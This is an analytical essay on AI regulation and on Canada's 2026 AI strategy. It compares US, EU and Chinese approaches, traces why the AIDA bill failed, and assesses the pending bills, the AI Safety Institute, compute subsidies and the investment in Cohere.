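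The action plan that followed in July 2025, *Winning the Race*, proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. It also called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The plan evidently treated some safeguards as ways to help the United States win.

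The larger fight has been over state laws. Google had asked the administration for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI argued that state rules could weaken both the economy and national security. Companies reasonably object to following up to fifty sets of rules. But a single strict federal law would solve that problem as well as a weak one, so the objection isn't an argument against regulation itself.

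In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and senators' objections included states' rights and the protection of children. In December 2025 Trump renewed the effort by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws.

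On 4 June 2026, the day Canada published its strategy, two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

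By September, members of both chambers of the U.S. Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In December, Transformer described three major proposals for frontier AI, including a revised bill from Trahan. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model. None of these proposals has become law.

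US states regulated AI in the meantime. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state.

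The race argument has persuaded the president more than it has persuaded legislators, but it may still have helped keep the state laws mild. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue. The legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million. Companies also lobbied against the law on grounds of cost, so it's hard to know how much fear of China contributed.

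### Why Europe postponed its rules

In the EU, the argument has been about economic decline more than security. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators. He wanted hundreds of billions of euros in extra investment each year and a more unified market, as well as simpler rules. Simplifying rules costs a government the least, which may be one reason it came first.

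On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), usually called the digital omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

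| Part of the AI Act | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Rules apply from August 2026 | Rules apply from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | Rules apply from August 2027 | Rules apply from August 2028 |
| Staff training | Companies must ensure sufficient AI literacy | Companies must take measures to support AI literacy |
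| Sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban on AI systems that make them | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Labels on the output of existing generative systems | Required from August 2026 | Required from December 2026 |

The EU weakened the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, isn't quite right to say that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient usually falls outside the high-risk rules.

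The official reasons for the delay were practical. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Without the delay, companies would have had to follow the rules before it was settled how they could demonstrate compliance.

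Competitiveness still influenced how politicians presented the change. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) notes that they spoke of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness", as if they had listened to Draghi. She believes that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". For critics like her, delaying an excessive rule from 2026 to 2027 hardly helps the companies that must follow it.

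The EU kept its rules for the most capable models and gave its AI Office new powers to demand information, order changes and fine the companies that make them. It would have relaxed those rules if it had acted mainly to win a race for frontier AI. The delay benefits companies that sell software for hiring, exams and lending. It will bring Europe no closer to having a frontier lab, and people who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 more months for the law's protection.

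Canadian exporters also get more time to comply. A Toronto company that sells hiring software in Germany will have to follow the EU's rules from December 2027, whatever Canada requires.

### How China regulates while it competes

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer such services to the public must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. But in January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies and that China would obviously not do the same to its own.

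The delays seem to have shortened once regulators and companies knew what to do. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and by March 2025 regulators had registered 346 generative AI services. Abiri cites Baidu's delay to show that China regulates AI, and the faster approvals that followed to show that regulation needn't hold companies back. These points are consistent if the delay came mostly from starting a new system.

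The gap narrowed between January 2024 and February 2025, and these rules were in force the whole time. This is good evidence that a country can catch up quickly while checking models before release. Chinese labs might have caught up even faster without the checks, but the rules apply to services for the public, so a lab can keep training its next model while it waits for approval of the last one.

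China's government has also loosened its rules under pressure to compete. A draft of its 2023 rules would have required a licence for every service and made companies guarantee that their output was true. The final version dropped both requirements. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China has been strategically lenient and that this may give its firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. China's leaders kept the controls on political content, which matter most to the Communist Party, and relaxed those that hindered development. China's example is therefore better evidence that AI can be regulated than that China's rules are good, because a model that complies with censorship rules can still be unsafe.

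Each government also cites the other as a reason to avoid binding international limits. American officials have argued that authoritarian rivals would ignore a cap on frontier models, and China opposes any framework that might contain its progress. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but according to Abiri, its only binding commitment was to meet again.

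## Canada's failed AI law and the rules that followed

Canada's government tried to regulate AI earlier than most. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, as one of three parts of Bill C-27. The other two parts would have replaced the federal privacy law for businesses and set up a tribunal to hear privacy appeals. More than four years later, Canada has no general AI law.

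### What AIDA would have required

AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact" systems. A bank that used one to screen loan applications, for example, would have had to look for risks of harm or bias, reduce them, and check that its precautions worked. It would also have had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the industry minister if the system caused serious harm or seemed likely to.

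The bank couldn't have learned from the bill whether its system was high-impact, because the cabinet would have set the criteria later, in regulations. The cabinet would also have decided many details of how companies had to assess risks and keep records. Officials expected to spend about two years writing these regulations after the bill passed.

In November 2023, 17 months after the bill was introduced, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact system. These covered employment, access to services, biometrics, the moderation and recommendation of online content, health care, courts and policing. He also proposed duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which the original bill hadn't addressed separately.

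A company that broke the main duties could have been fined up to $10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to $25 million or 5 percent for the worst offences, such as releasing a system knowing that it was likely to cause serious injury, if it then caused such injury. Individuals could have gone to prison. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the two maximum fines would have been $300 million and $500 million.

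The minister would have enforced most of AIDA. He could have ordered an audit, or told a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The act would also have let him delegate these powers to an AI and data commissioner, but the commissioner would have been an official in his department.

### Objections from both directions

Ana Brandusescu and Renee Sieber of McGill University objected that the department was trying to promote AI and regulate it at the same time. In 1974, the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the agency had similarly both promoted nuclear reactors and judged their safety. An official who finds a fault in a product the minister has just praised is in an awkward position, even if nobody tells them to ignore it.

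The department held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it, and Blair Attard-Frost, who studies AI governance, was among those who criticised this. The department later counted about 300 meetings on Bill C-27, but Andrew Clement of the University of Toronto went through the list and found that most were with businesses and their associations. Brandusescu and Sieber also complained that the bill did little for workers, including the people who label data for AI systems.

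AIDA exempted federal institutions, including the RCMP, the national police force, and many critics wanted the law to cover them. The RCMP had used Clearview AI, a service that matches faces against billions of photographs from the web, and in 2021 the privacy commissioner found that this broke privacy law. Federal departments must follow a 2019 directive on automated decisions, but it is an internal policy, and people harmed by a decision can't rely on it as they could on a statute.

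Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, pointed to a gap in the definition of harm, which covered only injury, property damage and economic loss suffered by individuals. An AI system that spread false claims before an election could do a lot of damage without harming any one person in these ways.

Businesses complained about cost, vagueness and the risk that Canadian rules wouldn't match those in their larger markets, above all the United States. An Amazon representative told MPs in February 2024 that the amended bill would treat a police officer's use of auto-correct on a traffic ticket as high-impact. The example was a little unfair, since regulations could have excluded it, but it showed the problem with listing whole fields rather than dangerous uses. In 2023, Tobi Lütke, the head of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, had written "We don't need more referees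 in Canada. We need more builders" in rejecting even the government's voluntary code for generative AI.

Some Canadian AI researchers and business people supported the bill. In April 2023 more than 70 of them, including Yoshua Bengio, urged Parliament to pass it quickly and improve it through regulations. They saw its flexibility as an advantage, because a detailed law written in 2022 would have been out of date by the end of that year. But companies couldn't budget for rules that didn't exist, and rights groups feared that a future cabinet would define "high-impact" narrowly under pressure from industry. Both objections were reasonable, and a list of covered uses in the original bill would have largely answered them.

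### Why the bill died

On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ended the session, and the bills that hadn't passed died with it, including Bill C-27, which was still in a House of Commons committee after two and a half years.

The bill died that week because Trudeau resigned, but it was still in committee because of earlier delays. The House had approved it in principle in April 2023, and the committee began hearings that September but didn't start going through the text line by line until April 2024. MPs took the privacy part first and got stuck on the proposed tribunal, so they never reached AIDA. The Liberals had no majority and couldn't move the bill forward alone. From late September, a dispute over documents about a green technology fund also blocked most business in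 the full House.

Drafting and timing explain most of the failure. The government left out a definition that everyone needed, took more than a year to supply it, and tied the AI law to a privacy bill that had its own problems. If fear of losing investment had been decisive, Champagne would probably have withdrawn AIDA or reduced its scope, but he added duties for general-purpose AI. Business lobbying may have lengthened the hearings, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the bill's defects, because the lobbyists' best arguments were about those defects.

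Competitiveness better explains why AIDA didn't come back. After the April 2025 election, Mark Carney's new government could have introduced a corrected version. In June, Solomon said instead that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He said regulation would still come, in steps, but he saw little prospect of global rules when the United States and China didn't want to be constrained.

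That reasoning is somewhat persuasive for frontier AI, since Canada is a small market and a developer could release its models there later. It is much less persuasive for most of the uses on Champagne's list. A rule on AI in hiring would have applied to American and Canadian software alike if it was sold in Canada, so it wouldn't have put Canadian sellers at a disadvantage at home. Small companies would have been hurt the most.

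### After Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June because of messages about violence. Its staff had discussed telling the police but decided that the account didn't show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. The company contacted the police only after the shooting. Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and the company then agreed to report dangerous users more readily.

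The case weakened the argument for leaving safety to companies. OpenAI's monitoring had found the account and its staff had read the messages, but the company alone decided what to do next. AIDA probably wouldn't have helped, because reports under it would have gone to the industry minister and covered harm from high-impact systems, not dangerous users.

A duty to tell the police is also hard to write well. Suppose ten million Canadians use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only one in every 10,000 other users would still send the police about 1,000 false reports. Companies would also have to examine private conversations, including those of people who use a chatbot because they are afraid to talk to anyone else. A high threshold for reporting would spare these people but may miss an attacker.

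Four months after the shooting, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence. Marc Miller, the culture minister responsible for the bill, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when defending it before a committee, as MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports.

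Much of the bill has older origins. In February 2024, Trudeau's government proposed an online harms law, Bill C-63, with a digital safety commission and a similar duty for social media companies. Bill C-63 died in the same prorogation as AIDA. The shooting is most likely to have influenced the parts about chatbots and violence, although US lawsuits over suicides by chatbot users had already drawn attention to the issue.

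Solomon's language changed too. In September he promised a regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*), and by November he was calling the safety of Canadians the government's "number one priority" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). This was very different from his first speeches, but he was now talking mainly about children, privacy and personal data, and a government can be strict about these without regulating the development of frontier models.

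### What AI for All promised

The Government of Canada promised new laws in only some areas when it published its strategy in June 2026. It said it would introduce online safety laws and modernise consumer privacy law, with a fundamental right to privacy and better protection for children's information. It wanted to stop companies from misusing personal data for surveillance pricing, in which a seller sets a customer's price based on what it knows about them. It would also give people legal tools against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Bill C-16, a criminal bill from December 2025, had already proposed to outlaw sharing sexual deepfakes without consent.

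The government chose weaker tools for AI systems themselves. It will "work on" transparency, including watermarks that identify AI-generated content. A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme is meant to help buyers recognise trustworthy products, and the Standards Council of Canada will get renewed funding for AI standards. The government plans to work with frontier AI companies and international partners on cyber and national security threats from the most advanced systems, rather than impose duties on the companies.

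Certification can change behaviour if customers insist on it. A hospital might refuse to buy an uncertified diagnostic tool, and a small Canadian supplier could use the certificate to compete with a better-known American one. Certification has much less effect on a company whose product people already want. OpenAI would lose few ChatGPT users by not applying, and the developer of a dangerous model could stay out of the programme.

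DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) describes the strategy's approach as targeted legislation in place of a standalone AI law. This avoids AIDA's biggest mistake, which was trying to cover every risky use in one bill before anyone had decided which uses were risky. But a risk that has no bill of its own may not be regulated at all.

### The bills before Parliament

Three federal bills now matter most for how AI and online companies treat Canadians. None was law in early December 2026.

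| Bill | Main contents | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C-34, Safe Social Media Act | Duties for social media and major chatbots, a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, a new Digital Safety Commission | In a House of Commons committee, with amendments due in the new year |
| C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act | A new privacy law for businesses, including rules on automated decisions | Before the House of Commons, where MPs have begun to study it |
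| C-22, on lawful access | Powers for authorities to obtain digital information | Back in the House of Commons after the Senate amended it |

Miller introduced C-34 on 10 June. The bill would require large platforms and major chatbots to adopt safety plans to protect children, and the new commission would judge whether the plans were adequate. The ban on accounts for under-16s would come first, and a social media company could then get an exemption if the commission approved its plan. MediaPolicy.ca notes that the ban might start before the commission was ready to approve any plans. It also expects the ban to be challenged on freedom of expression grounds.

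C-34 shares AIDA's weakness of leaving much of its content for later. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill hands to the cabinet or to the commission, which doesn't exist yet. When MPs asked what a platform would have to do to win an exemption, Miller said the regulator would work out the guidelines. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill was an important first step but that its effect would depend on the details.

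Parliament could decide the main points now and sensibly leave fast-changing details, such as those of chatbot design, to a regulator. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary suggested that the bill require every safety plan to address addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. Companies would then know what to prepare for, and the commission could still set the technical requirements. The Liberals now have a majority, so C-34, unlike AIDA, could easily pass with its gaps unfilled.

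Solomon introduced C-36 on 15 June to replace the main part of the 25-year-old federal privacy law for businesses. The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and regulate automated decisions. Federal rules could therefore cover a bank's loan-screening system after all, but only as part of privacy law. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* points out that the government has dropped the separate tribunal proposed in C-27, removing the dispute that had held up that bill.

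The maximum penalties in C-36 are the same as AIDA's. Gowling WLG gives them as $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, and $25 million or 5 percent for certain offences. The highest fine under the present law is $100,000. Companies have plenty of time to prepare, since the new law isn't expected to take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

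Critics have again objected to combining the promotion and regulation of AI. C-36 would move enforcement of business privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government, to the new commission. In its campaign *Fix Bill C-36*, the Canadian digital rights group OpenMedia objects that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Morin (2026) reported on 1 December in *Le projet de loi C-36 à l'étude* that the Bloc Québécois supports the bill in principle but has a similar concern about the regulator's accountability.

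A commission would be more independent than AIDA's commissioner, who would have worked inside the industry department. Still, C-36 would make privacy enforcement stronger but less independent than it is now under the Privacy Commissioner. The government could keep most of the benefit by giving the Privacy Commissioner the same powers, but it would lose the convenience of a single regulator for cases that involve both privacy and safety, such as a chatbot that stores a child's conversations.

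C-22 is the furthest along, though it isn't mainly about AI. The Senate passed it 58 to 6 on 3 December (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). Senators rejected an amendment that would have stopped the government from using one part of the bill to make companies decrypt information or weaken encryption. C-22 could therefore reduce users' privacy, which C-36 is meant to protect.

### The AI Safety Institute

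The Canadian AI Safety Institute does most federal work on frontier risks. It began with a budget of $50 million over five years. The institute is part of Solomon's department and works with the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that also helps run the national AI strategy. The government has now promised $50 million to expand the institute's work on emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models".

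The strategy doesn't give a timeline for spending the new money. If it adds to the original budget and also covers five years, the institute would have about $20 million a year, enough for a serious research programme but far less than a frontier company spends. The new $50 million is a tenth of the financing that the Business Development Bank will offer smaller firms to adopt AI. Safety research needn't cost as much as adoption, so the comparison doesn't prove neglect, but it gives an idea of the government's priorities.

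Access to models may matter more to the institute than money. It can download and test open models freely, and it can use commercial chatbots as any customer can. But it needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards, and it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. Companies can therefore refuse testing before release, which is often the most useful kind because the developer can still fix problems before the public is exposed to them.

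### What binds frontier developers today

No Canadian law in force sets safety rules specifically for frontier AI. A developer doesn't have to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before releasing it in Canada. It also doesn't have to publish a safety framework, report dangerous incidents to an AI regulator or give the Canadian AI Safety Institute access to the model.

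Developers do have to obey the laws that apply to other businesses. Federal privacy law covers how they collect and use personal information, and the Privacy Commissioner used it to open an investigation into ChatGPT in 2023. But the commissioner can't fine a company for most violations or order it to change, and has to go to court if it refuses to change. Quebec has a stricter privacy law, with large fines and a duty to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. Criminal, consumer protection, competition and human rights law can also apply, and people harmed by an AI system can sue. Most of these laws work only after someone has been hurt, so they protect poorly against rare but very large accidents.

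The voluntary code that Lütke rejected is the closest thing Canada has to rules for advanced AI. Companies that sign it, as Cohere did, promise to assess risks, test their systems and monitor them after release. Companies that break these promises face no penalty under the code.

If passed, C-34 and C-36 would fill only part of this gap, because they would regulate how chatbots treat their users and how companies handle personal data. A model that gave teenagers good advice and kept its users' data safe could comply with both and still help someone break into a power company's network. AIDA might eventually have done more, since Champagne's amendments covered general-purpose systems, but that depended on regulations that were never written.

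Pressure from Washington could be one reason for the gap. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that, within the same two weeks of June 2026, the government introduced C-34 and C-36 and moved to block rules that would make streaming companies help pay for Canadian content. But fear of American retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because C-34 would regulate American social media and chatbot companies too.

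Canada could require some transparency at little cost. A Canadian law could accept the safety frameworks that California already makes the largest developers publish, and require companies to send their incident reports to Ottawa as well. A company would save almost nothing by leaving Canada to avoid these requirements, so competitiveness is a weak argument against them.

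## Where Canada's 2026 strategy puts its money

The Canadian government has put off many decisions about AI rules but has been quicker to spend. Geist (2026) called spending "the easy part" in *AI for All, Details to Follow*. Where the money goes helps show whether adoption comes first, as the government claims.

A government spokesperson said the strategy includes $2.3 billion in "new and expanded" funding, according to an article on the website of FIPA, a privacy group in British Columbia. (Amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked US$.) The spokesperson was probably counting nine amounts in the strategy that add up to $2.33 billion.

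| Programme | New money | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund | $700 million | Selling AI products |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | Selling AI products |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | $500 million | Adoption |
| First "AI mission", on health | $200 million | Adoption |
| Commercialisation at Mila, Vector and Amii | $130 million | Selling AI products |
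| Health Sector Data Space | $100 million | Health research |
| VITAL, a hospital data platform | $100 million | Health research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | Safety |
| Creative Technology Program | $50 million | Adoption |

On this rough sorting, $1.33 billion goes to companies that build and sell AI, and $750 million to helping people and businesses use it. Counting the Business Development Bank's $500 million in adoption financing, which doesn't seem to be part of the $2.3 billion, would make the two nearly equal. Even a nearly equal split is surprising for a strategy based on the idea that Canadians will benefit from AI mainly by using it. None of the nine amounts is specifically for the armed forces or for building a model to rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

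The strategy also mentions funding announced earlier, including more than $2 billion for compute, and $1.75 billion for venture capital and $1.7 billion for attracting talent from the 2025 budget. Adding these to the new amounts gives nearly $8 billion, more than three times the real increase.

Later announcements are just as easy to count twice. MobileSyrup's *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding* (2026) reports that Solomon announced $500 million for AI in October. The strategy already had three programmes of exactly that size, so this was probably one of them.

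Four American companies plan to spend far more than Canada. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 at about US$220 billion for Amazon, up to US$205 billion for Alphabet, about US$170 billion for Microsoft and up to US$145 billion for Meta. Together that is roughly US$2 billion a day. Canada's $2.3 billion, which is meant to last for years, is worth about US$1.6 billion, less than one day of the four companies' planned spending.

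They don't spend all of this on AI, but the gap is so large that no plausible Canadian budget could make Canada one of the developers of the most capable models. The gap matters much less for adoption, because a dentist in Moncton can rent what Amazon and Microsoft have built.

### Will the money get businesses to use AI?

The government's main programmes for raising business adoption to 60 percent by 2034 are the Business Development Bank's LIFT financing and the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative. These programmes will work only if a lack of money is holding businesses back. But in Statistics Canada's spring survey, far more businesses considered AI irrelevant to them than named cost as a barrier. A loan won't persuade a roofer that AI is useful, but it could help a food processor that already knows which inspection system it wants. Firms like the food processor may account for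 more of the economic gain.

The amounts are also small for such an ambitious target. Canada has roughly 1.1 million businesses with employees, and about 450,000 of them would have to start using AI. Spread evenly, $1 billion comes to about $2,200 per business, enough for a few people to use a chatbot for about a year but not for much custom software or training.

Canada can therefore reach the target only if most firms adopt AI without federal help. This may well happen, since the adoption rate tripled in the two years before the strategy. But the national rate won't show whether the programmes worked, because firms that would have bought the software anyway will also accept help paying for it. The government could instead compare firms that narrowly qualified for support with firms that narrowly missed out.

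Cheaper measures might do more. According to the Government of Canada, nearly half of small-business owners have tried generative AI, so many probably need someone who can fit it into their business more than they need a loan. The government plans to give every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents", and graduates who used these throughout their studies could fill that need.

Public services are the other big opportunity for adoption. The government will recruit technical staff through a fellowship programme and speed up federal purchases of AI. Its $200 million health mission is meant to improve care, but the provinces run the hospitals, so Ottawa can't do that alone.

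### Subsidies for compute

The public supercomputer is mainly for researchers, though smaller companies will also be able to use it. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) invited applications for the project in April, seven weeks before the strategy came out. The project draws on money from the 2024 and 2025 budgets. The 2025 budget set aside $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'*.

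The government wants a "world-leading" supercomputer by 2031. That status would be hard to keep, because the chips that put a machine at the top of a ranking are ordinary a few years later. A Canadian machine in twentieth place would still be useful to a university group that wants to train its own models.

The Compute Access Fund is for companies that build AI products. It began in March 2025 with $300 million, and the strategy adds $700 million, for a total of $1 billion. Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees, and either revenue or a first large round of venture capital. They must also have a plan for selling their product, and their compute costs must be between $100,000 and $5 million.

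On 26 November 2026 Solomon announced new rules that favour Canadian suppliers. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026) reports that the fund will cover up to 80 percent of costs if the supplier is Canadian-owned, and up to 50 percent otherwise. In its first phase, the fund covered 67 percent of the cost of any compute in Canada, including compute from local subsidiaries of foreign companies.

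This advantage lets a Canadian-owned supplier charge up to two and a half times the foreign price before a customer receiving the full subsidy would pay less by switching. A start-up that buys $1 million of compute from a foreign-owned supplier now pays $500,000 itself. If a Canadian-owned supplier charged $2 million for the same service, the start-up would pay only $400,000, but taxpayers would pay $1.6 million instead of $500,000.

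Competition between Canadian suppliers could keep prices down, but it needs spare capacity, which is scarce now. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the AI company Transformer Lab told BetaKit for *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). Until suppliers build more, part of the subsidy may raise their profits. Higher profits would encourage them to build, which Solomon has given as one aim of the new rules, but taxpayers may be paying for that incentive as well as for start-ups' computing.

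The fund has supported 89 companies. It gave $66 million to 44 in May and more than $52 million to another 45 in November, an average of about $1.3 million each. At that average, the full $1 billion would support around 750 companies. The first awards came ten months after applications closed in July 2025, a long wait for a start-up whose competitors release new products every few weeks. The current round is open only to projects in health and life sciences.

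### Who will build the data centres?

Large data centres cost too much for the fund, so the government is trying to attract private investors. From 15 January to 15 February 2026, it invited proposals for Canadian-controlled data centres of more than 100 megawatts (Government of Canada, *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*). The best proposals would get a memorandum of understanding, an agreement to keep working on a deal. The law firm Torys noted in *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026) that the government gave few details on how a memorandum would lead to actual support.

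In December 2024 Trudeau's government promised $15 billion in loans and investment for data centres. The programme never started, and Carney's first budget, in 2025, included no new capital for such deals, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. In May 2026 the government announced that it was moving ahead on a project with the telecoms company TELUS.

The partnerships under negotiation in June proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, about 15 percent of the 5.5 gigawatts that the strategy expects commercial users to need. The projects could later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. BetaKit quotes a Boston Consulting Group estimate that Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity today, so even 850 megawatts would be a large increase.

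Private investors would have to pay for nearly all of it. Bell, another telecoms company, has announced a $50 billion buildout around a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Saskatchewan. At the same price per gigawatt, 850 megawatts would cost about $35 billion, or 15 times the strategy's new funding.

The 2026 budget, on 5 November, promised a way to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts. A developer needs customers to sign long contracts before a bank will lend it the money to build, and it would rather sign with a large American company than with a start-up that might not exist in three years. The government could offer a backstop, gathering a group of start-ups and promising to cover their contracts if they fail to pay. It could also sign an offtake agreement, committing to buy a certain amount of compute itself.

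Sean Mullin, who helped design the earlier compute strategy as an economic adviser to the prime minister, told BetaKit that 500 megawatts was a reasonable target. He called it "quite a lot right now" but said it might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

If demand grows as he expects, the guarantees could cost almost nothing, because other customers would take over the capacity of any start-up that failed. If demand fell, many start-ups would fail together and the government would have to pay for computers nobody wanted. A guarantee looks cheap in a budget because the government pays only if things go wrong, so it should publish the most it could lose.

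### Canadian owners, foreign chips

The November rules for the Compute Access Fund contain the government's clearest definition of sovereign AI so far, according to *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026). A sovereign supplier must be incorporated in Canada and owned and operated by Canadians. It must also make its decisions in Canada and keep and process data there.

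Ownership matters because a data centre's location gives only limited protection. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. A Canadian bank's files on an Amazon server in Montréal could still be subject to an American order.

The definition leaves out chips, so a company can qualify as fully sovereign even if all its chips are American. But the government wrote in the strategy that it wanted infrastructure that doesn't depend on "platforms that can be restricted or withdrawn" by a foreign government, and the US government can restrict access to those chips.

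But a foreign government can cut off a cloud service in a day, as happened with Anthropic's models in June. A chip embargo would affect Canada more gradually. Chips already in the country would normally keep working, and Canada would have perhaps a few years to find other suppliers as machines broke down or became too slow. Canadian ownership is therefore worth paying for because it gives the country time, but it doesn't make the country independent.

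Making Canada self-sufficient in chips would cost far more than the strategy provides. The government plans to strengthen chip design and manufacturing, partly by turning the National Research Council's Photonics Fabrication Centre into a separate business, but the centre makes light-based components rather than AI processors. Tenstorrent, an AI chip designer founded in Toronto, has been lobbying for federal data centre money and sovereign AI contracts, according to The Logic. Using its chips would reduce dependence on Nvidia, though foreign factories would presumably still have to make them.

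Leela Polushin, a spokesperson for the industry department, told McIntyre that the definition applies only to the fund, though the principle is the same elsewhere. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank that welcomed the definition, wants similar criteria for federal contracts in general so that public money doesn't go to foreign companies.

A strict ownership rule would make sense for a system that holds health records or runs a power grid. For a tool that summarises public documents, it could leave a department with a worse or more expensive product without protecting anything important.

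### The bet on Cohere

The strategy's money for national champions was supposed to come mainly from the $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund. The government could also use the Canada Strong Fund, a sovereign wealth fund that will start with $25 billion, according to BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed*. On 29 October 2026, Carney committed up to $1.6 billion to Cohere alone, over three times the size of the growth fund. With that decision, the federal government put far more into selling AI than into adoption.

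*'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cohere was seeking $7 billion from investors at a valuation of $35.7 billion. If the valuation includes the new money, the federal share will be about 4.5 percent. The other investors include Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl.

In return, Cohere promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and spend at least $1.7 billion on computing infrastructure there, both by 2030. It will also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) wrote in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* that the government will pay in stages and check progress.

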